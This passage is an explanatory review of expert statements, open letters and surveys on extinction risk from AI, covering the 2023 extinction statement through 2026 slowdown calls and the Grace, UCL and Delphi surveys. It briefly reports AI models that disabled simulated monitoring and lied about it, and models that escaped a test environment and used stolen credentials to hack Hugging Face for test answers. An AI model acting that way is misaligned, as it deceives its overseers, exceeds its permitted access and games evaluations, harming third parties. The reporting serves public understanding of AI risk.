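On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reports that more than 100 professors of AI signed. No leader of Meta had signed.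 The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so its list is more reliable than the early list of signatories to the pause letter.

The Center deliberately kept the statement short. Its preamble, quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, says that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Researchers who have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish have less reason to do so once everyone knows that hundreds of their colleagues have spoken.

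Signing the sentence doesn't commit a person to any particular probability, date, cause or policy. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% over a century could sign, and so could someone who puts it at 50% within ten years. About 8 billion people are alive, so even a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths. A person who is 99.9% sure humanity will survive AI could therefore still call the risk a global priority.

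The words "from AI" are just as broad. They cover both terrorists using AI to design a virus and an AI system escaping human control, so a signatory could reject instrumental convergence. The sentence also does not rank extinction above present harms. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that society must address both.

Two of the signatories have since put numbers on the risk, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which includes outcomes short of extinction. On timing, safety advocates say in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that their case never depended on AGI arriving soon.

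A missing name is even harder to interpret. A professor might have declined because the risk seemed negligible, because other problems seemed more urgent, or because several signatories ran companies that stood to profit from AI. Others may never have heard of the statement. LeCun has explained his view elsewhere, but most people who didn't sign have not. Nobody recorded how many AI professors considered the statement and declined to sign it, so we can't tell from the hundred who signed what share of the field agrees. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers in general believe, because they also include people who have no cause to promote.

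One critic, an AGI researcher, argued in The Conversation that companies had commercial incentives to manufacture fear, and that the idea of AI as an existential threat came more from 17th-century philosophy than from computer science. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* reported complaints from others that the signatories had overlooked biased algorithms, exploited workers, stolen data and the energy used in computing.

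The sentence still had political influence. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk, describes the episode.

### *Nature*'s editorial and a reply from Cambridge

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They reported that many AI researchers and ethicists they had spoken to were frustrated by such talk, though they gave no count.

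The editors objected to two effects of doomsday talk. First, they argued, describing AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Both objections could be correct even if the risk of extinction were real.

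The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). Price was a former academic director of CSER, the Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, and Connelly was its director at the time. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They objected more strongly to the editors' phrase "fearmongering narratives", because they thought a journal needed very strong evidence before it dismissed a risk of this size. They held that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

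Price and Connelly illustrated the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold. NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers estimated the real rate at about one in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggested using commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

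Airlines can calculate their accident rate from millions of flights, but no such record exists for AGI systems. Price and Connelly relied instead on the standing of the scientists giving the warning. This leads back to Kak's point, because people who disagree about the risk also disagree about whose expertise counts.

### The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The Institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

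In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) lists the best-known signatories for the Institute. They include Bengio, Hinton and Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. No head of a leading AI company is on the list, although three had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. That statement required nothing specific of them, whereas a prohibition would restrict their businesses.

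Even signatories disagreed about what the statement meant. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The conditions allow both readings, because the prohibition is permanent unless developers can prove their systems safe and win over the public. The Institute did not specify whose agreement would make up a scientific consensus, so determined dissenters might block one.

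The second condition would let the public refuse a superintelligent system even if every scientist considered it safe. This has little to do with extinction and is close to the ethics critics' question of who gets to decide. Signatories' reasons for signing also varied. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, for example, complained of AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads".

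### How the *International AI Safety Report* handles disagreement

After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments commissioned a regular scientific review, which Bengio chairs. Over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Its senior advisers included Hinton, Russell, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Roel Dobbe, who with Raji had criticised *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was one of many informal reviewers.

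Bengio and colleagues did not ask all the contributors to agree. They state that contributors "differ on some points" and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual, including Bengio. They make no policy recommendations, so contributors did not have to take a position on a pause. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. In the second, they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced systems, and left the earlier topics mainly to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel.

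The narrower scope makes agreement easier but omits several of the ethics critics' main subjects. It still includes some concerns about present harm, including job losses, emotional dependence on chatbots and too much trust in automated advice. The panel as a whole did not endorse the contents as a ranking of AI's dangers.

Bengio and colleagues treat the dispute over loss of control as something to explain. Their definition covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such a case would require three things:

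- The systems would need the ability to undermine control, for example by deceiving the people who monitor them.
- They would need a tendency to use that ability, either because someone directed them to or because they had acquired goals that their developers did not intend.
- People would have to deploy them where they had enough access to do damage, such as in cloud computing or an energy grid.

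Experts disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI. Some expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities. Others expect that it will, but trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Still others consider human extinction plausible. Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" rather than averaging these opinions into one probability.

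They concluded from the evidence available before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated monitoring and then lied about it, but AI agents still consistently failed at long tasks. But the length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months, so the conclusion was likely to become outdated quickly.

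By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a shared research agenda, listed methods for assessing both loss of control and AI's wider effects on society.

### AI company employees ask for a way to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, so this was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. But it happened outside the laboratory, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

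A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI that speeds up its own development could advance faster than people can understand or control. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, and the software developer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

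The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one. Hadas Gold of CNN nevertheless reported that the employees had urged the government to slow AI development. OpenAI's endorsement of the letter was also cautious. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

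The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collected the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that some signatories run AI companies and "could just stop". Other critics suspected established firms of wanting rules to keep out competitors, much as the AGI researcher in The Conversation had suspected commercial motives in 2023.

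The signatories' answer to Sinofsky was that a company stopping alone would fall behind less careful rivals. That explains why they wanted coordination, but it doesn't show that they would accept a slowdown once the tools existed. The AI companies were also divided. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' public discussion was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

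Company staff have also taken up subjects that ethics critics work on. In another 2026 letter, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

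### The September 2026 calls for a slowdown

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligent system. Unlike the 2023 signatories, he specified an event, a period and a minimum probability.

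On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon agreed, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

Amodei expected that progress would "still seem fast", so his proposal differed from the pause called for in 2023. He wanted independent evaluators to have offices, badges and laptops inside AI companies, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising this. He also wanted democratic governments to help companies coordinate, and then to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, although he acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion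 that their companies could not ensure safety alone.

Supporters of the slowdown gave somewhat different reasons for it. Amodei emphasised giving researchers time to prevent harm, while Altman had spoken in July of giving society time to "harden around" new capabilities. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape control could accept Altman's reason while rejecting the usual argument for extinction risk.

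Hubinger's post came a few weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and commentators widely treated it as either a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. The marketing explanation fits a company's executives better than it fits Coxon, who had left. Others attacked the numerical estimates, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a dismissal of them as "gut feeling".

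## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Two large surveys have asked AI researchers about the dangers of AI since the release of ChatGPT. In the first, half of the researchers gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the second, by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3.4% mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most. Both results can be true, though they seem to conflict, and commentators have read too much into each.

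### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most people who cite it mean the 2023 survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) first reported its results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025. The findings are older than the journal date suggests, because every respondent answered in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out.

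Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods in October 2025 that the 2024 results were "coming soon". They do not appear to have come out by December 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for researchers' opinions.

Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The sample is closer to mainstream machine learning than any list of signatories, though it includes people in industry and any safety or ethics specialists who publish at those venues.

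Each respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about "future AI advances" causing this, and the second was about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the wording of the first.

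Respondents also answered a fourth question, in the same format as Müller and Bostrom's. They had to assume that there would at some point be high-level machine intelligence, here meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of the question's five outcomes was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Subject of the question | Replies | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
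|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. On the first question, at least a quarter of the answers were 19% or higher.

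The extinction questions cover both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose their power. Headlines in January 2024 loosely reported the answers as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments.

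In 2023, respondents in universities and in industry both gave a median probability of 5% for an existential catastrophe. The median was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. The typical academic in this sample therefore thought such a catastrophe unlikely but did not dismiss it. In Donald Michie's 1973 poll, about half of the computer scientists called the risk of a machine takeover negligible.

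The 2023 answers also help address an old doubt about whether Müller and Bostrom's poll was representative, since most of its replies came from people at specialist conferences. The 29 highly cited authors in that poll put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 8% on average, close to the 9% from Grace's much larger sample on a similar five-point scale. The two polls defined machine intelligence differently, so the match may be partly luck.

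### Other opinions in the same survey

A person's p(doom) is a poor guide to whether they welcome AI. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

AI researchers are split almost evenly over whether AI should advance faster or slower. Grace and colleagues asked them which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster progress and 27% the current speed. The survey took place about six months after the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

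In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. The definition of safety research was broad, with examples that included policy research, work on making models easier to interpret, and research on existential risk. Half of the respondents also saw an example about bias in AI models, which made no difference to the result.

Another set of questions described Stuart Russell's King Midas problem, the worry that advanced AI will do what people literally request even if they meant something else. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Many could therefore have agreed with part of Andrew Ng's 2015 position, that a remote danger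 may be real but not yet deserve much work.

Respondents were more sceptical about power-seeking, which is central to many arguments about loss of control. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median answer was below even odds for only one trait, "take actions to attain power".

Finally, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The question didn't specify whose concerns, and many respondents may have been thinking of the general public. Even so, the answers help explain how the same community can assign catastrophe a 5% probability and still be impatient with much of the public discussion of it.

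### How wording changes the answers

Framing effects are changes in survey answers caused by the wording of a question. Grace and colleagues tested for these by giving random groups different versions of a question, and they found large effects.

The mean answers to the extinction questions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so a consistent person would never give it a higher probability than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. Yet the mean was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI advances in general. The gap of 3.2 percentage points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 2022 answers showed the same pattern, at 20.5% and 15.7%. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

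Question format also affects the answers. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one 9% on average. This is well below the 16.2% from the first extinction question, even though respondents dividing the 100% were assuming that machines would surpass people at everything.

Forecasts of dates varied more. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues point out that the questions also differed in other ways, such as what came before them, and they do not know what explains the gap of about 70 years.

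The most extreme case comes from a different study, in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. One group first read examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than the other group's.

Grace doubts that AI researchers are as easily swayed. If they were, a median of 5% would mean very little. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would naturally type 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would type 5. She also notes that respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions. If careful thought led people towards tiny numbers, this group should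 have given lower probabilities.

Grace's first argument is persuasive against simple typing habits as an explanation. The second is weaker because, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. Trying the lightning example on AI researchers would be a better test. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that the typical respondent would not call the risk negligible under any of the survey's four wordings. The difference between 5% and 10% depends too heavily on the wording to mean much.

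### Dietterich's objection and Grace's reply

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined a 2023 invitation to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

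Only the fourth question asked respondents to assume something about high-level machine intelligence. The medians for the other three were as high or higher, so removing the assumption would still leave worrying numbers.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done anything like a careful risk analysis, and Grace and colleagues did not ask them to justify their figures. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it for a similar reason. He objected that the survey raised the prospect of extinction without saying how it would happen. He called such vague notions a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from more urgent problems, a version of the distraction argument.

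Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. In the *FAQ* she adds that people have often assumed nobody working in AI worries about it. Rough guesses can refute that assumption without showing that the true risk is anywhere near 5%, and Grace says the forecasts should not be treated as highly reliable.

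Other critics objected to the 2023 survey's funding, which came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, a funder that supports effective altruism. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce it elsewhere. But a funder's interests could still affect which topics researchers choose to survey, and Dietterich's complaint was about the choice of questions.

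### Who answered and who did not

About 85% of the invited researchers did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the survey would overstate how worried the field is.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and suppose that such people were *k* times as likely to respond as everyone else. Then the true share among all the researchers invited is

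*f* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

On the first extinction question, 47% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. If researchers who held that view were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share among all researchers would be 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would still be 23%.

Grace gives several reasons to think the bias was smaller than this. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who began answering, 95% finished. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich did. Even if all of them would have answered zero, the share giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance would fall only from 58% to 49%.

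She also looked at groups that responded at unusual rates. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe. Correcting for their low response rate would therefore make the results more pessimistic.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", which meant at most a few conversations, gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample. They are unlikely to have taken part in order to spread alarm about AI.

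This rebuts the charge that committed safety researchers produced the 5% median. It cannot rule out every kind of non-response bias, because a researcher who found the topic silly could have thought very little about it and also ignored the email. It also makes the survey harder to cite as expert opinion, because the respondents least likely to have an agenda say they have hardly thought about the question.

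Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", also received an invitation but did not reply. She said she generally ignores emails from strangers who want her to do more work, and suspected that other busy, senior people would do the same. Grace and colleagues reported that seniority made little difference to the answers of those who did respond.

Mitchell also criticizes Grace and colleagues for not recruiting from FAccT or AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. This criticism matters more for comparing the three groups. Some ethics critics publish elsewhere and may have received invitations, but the survey does not estimate their views separately.

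### Earlier surveys of academics

Grace and colleagues also collect results from related surveys by other teams. In a 2019 survey, 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, about 20% of those invited, gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%, compared with 5% in Grace's survey. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguistics researchers agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Agreeing that something is plausible doesn't imply a particular probability, and such a war might not cause extinction.

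The closest thing to a purely academic sample comes from a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors. When asked where "we will land with AI in the end", 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic, 15% were somewhat pessimistic and 2% were extremely pessimistic. This is consistent with Grace's finding that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. These answers don't show how many of the optimists also saw a small chance of disaster.

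Researchers who know AI well aren't necessarily good at forecasting. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to AI causing human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. Both figures are for extinction alone, which is one reason they are lower than Grace's.

### The UCL survey

The 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) avoids Dietterich's objection. Respondents answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" without suggested answers, so they would mention extinction only if it was already on their minds.

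After experimenting with automated methods, Ananya Karanam did most of the sorting by hand, reading thousands of the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam gives the frequencies for 3,718 answers and calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype" about extinction.

The full list of 50 categories complicates that conclusion. Existential risk (3.4%) came sixteenth, but no worry dominated, and several other categories cover related fears, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified concerns about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these five categories make up as much as 12% of the answers. The share could be lower because some answers may fall into several of the five. The percentages for all 50 categories add up to about 137%, so many answers must have received more than one code.

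The ethics critics' subjects were also uncommon in the answers. Bias appeared in 4.5%, privacy in 4.0%, concentrated power in 3.9% and inequality in 3.8%. Environmental harm and the handling of training data each appeared in less than 1.5%. Hype appeared in 5.1%, more than either bias or existential risk. If the 3.4% for existential risk showed that researchers aren't concerned about it, the 4.5% for bias would show that they are hardly concerned about bias, and nobody draws that conclusion.

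The most common worries were about how people use AI. Almost a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Few respondents gave specific cases, so "misuse" might mean anything from writing a student's essay to making a biological weapon. Karanam notes that this vagueness hides important differences in what people fear and whom they hold responsible.

The survey's response rate was only 4%, as Grace points out in the *FAQ*. She also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for reporting no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias and for excluding about 20% of the completed surveys. Grace leads a competing survey, but the low response rate is a real weakness because it could greatly bias the results in either direction. Even if people who worry most about existential risk were only a third as likely to respond as everyone else, though, their true share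 would still be below 10%, by the formula above with *k* equal to one third. Existential risk was therefore very probably not the leading worry of most AI researchers in 2024.

### Why a 5% median and a 3% share are compatible

Grace and colleagues asked how likely a catastrophe was, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what worried them most. A person's answer to one question doesn't determine their answer to the other.

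The share of researchers who name extinction as their greatest worry about AI can rise while the median estimate of its probability falls. In a hypothetical survey, 100 researchers all put the probability of extinction at 5%, but they worry more about AI flooding the internet with false information, which they consider certain. The median is 5%, and nobody names extinction as the greatest worry. If instead three researchers were sure of extinction and 97 thought it impossible, the median would fall to zero, while the share naming extinction would rise to 3%.

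Grace's survey contains direct evidence that researchers combine the two attitudes. It asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, which came second, and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were not set correctly ranked seventh in order of extreme concern, just below biased systems that worsen injustice. So researchers who gave a median of 5% or 10% for extinction also ranked misinformation above it, much as the UCL respondents did a year later.

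The two surveys fit together logically, but they leave a puzzle about priorities. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who believed this figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would probably put extinction first. Most researchers evidently don't, and there are several possible reasons:

- They may care more about harms that are certain or close at hand than about expected deaths.
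- They may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment, or of a catastrophe centuries away. Limiting the question to 100 years lowered the mean only slightly, however, from 16.2% to 14.4%.
- They may have written 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely", without believing the number firmly enough to act on it.

If the first reason applies, the disagreement is partly about values, and if the last applies, Grace's survey overstates how seriously researchers take the risk. Neither survey can show which reasons apply, because neither team asked the same people to give both a probability and a ranking and to explain how the two fit together.

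### AI safety leaders

In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

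The survey covered people selected for their interest in existential risk. The organisers chose whom to invite, some guests did not answer, and others may have withheld consent. People who thought the risk was tiny would seldom have made a career of working on it. Some AI safety researchers also complained that the guest list favoured one circle within their field. The 25% median is evidence of what prominent people in that circle believe, rather than of what AI safety researchers believe in general.

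Respondents also disagreed about what they were predicting. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like today's no longer existed.

The audience at a public event on AI risk can be even more pessimistic than the specialists. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted Grace's first extinction question. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among Grace's researchers. Slight differences in wording and answer format, and advances in AI between the two surveys, may partly explain the gap. People who attend an event about existential risk are also likely to be unusually worried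 about it.

In the summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted people who work on existential risk to put more effort into preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents on average leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, the field's traditional concern. The question was about changes to current spending, so this may just reflect the fact that misaligned AI already receives a larger share. Almost all of the preference for spending less came from people who expected AGI later than 2032.

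### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI research, policy, risk or governance, and asked them to compare many dangers. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

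The experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the following five years. Their choices were widely scattered:

| Risk | Share of experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Even the leading risk got only about twice that. The experts saw one another's arguments in the second and third rounds, so their disagreement can't come entirely from not knowing the other side's arguments.

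They also estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of 10% or more, assuming organisations and governments made no additional effort. "Dangerous capabilities", which covers AI systems that can deceive, design weapons or copy themselves, had the highest probability, at 21.5%. These numbers look far more alarming than Grace's, but the threshold for catastrophe was much lower. More than a million deaths qualified, as did financial losses above $100 billion or equally serious damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

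The way the experts were selected probably raised the numbers further. Some volunteered through a public form, and each rated only the risks they knew well. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

As in the larger surveys, the order of risks by severity differed from their order as main concerns. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth for expected severity, partly because everyone chose top concerns while only specialists rated severity. This difference is another reason not to infer how likely a person thinks a risk is from a list of their worries.

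Concentrated power was a prominent concern in several of these very different samples. In Grace's survey, 73% of respondents thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Power centralisation came second among the Delphi experts' top concerns, and the summit's guests most wanted extra effort against an AI-enabled seizure of power. The ethics critics have long written about who controls AI. These groups may imagine different culprits, such as a technology company or a dictator, but many people who disagree about extinction share this concern.

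### Which results can be compared

| Sample | Question | Event | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, October 2023 (1,321 answers) | Probability | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI authors, October 2023 (661 answers) | Probability | The same, through inability to control AI | No limit | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI authors, October 2023 (655 answers) | Probability | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
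| AI authors, mid-2024 (3,718 coded answers) | Greatest worry | Anything about AI | No limit | Malicious use 10.6%, alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
| Guests at an existential risk summit, February 2026 (59 answers) | Probability | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI risk experts, late 2025 (272 people) | Top three of 24 risks | Any harm from AI | 5 years | Weapons and cyberattacks 26.8%, power centralisation 23.5% |
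| AI risk experts, late 2025 (34 to 163 per risk) | Probability for each risk | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 5 years | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |

Comparisons within Grace's survey are the most reliable. The first two extinction questions had the same wording in 2022 and 2023. The medians did not change and the means hardly did, although only about 150 people answered each question in 2022. On the fourth question, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9% over the same period. So there is no sign that researchers became more pessimistic in the year that ChatGPT and the extinction statement made headlines. The comparison between universities and industry is also reasonable, since people in both answered the same questions in the same month.

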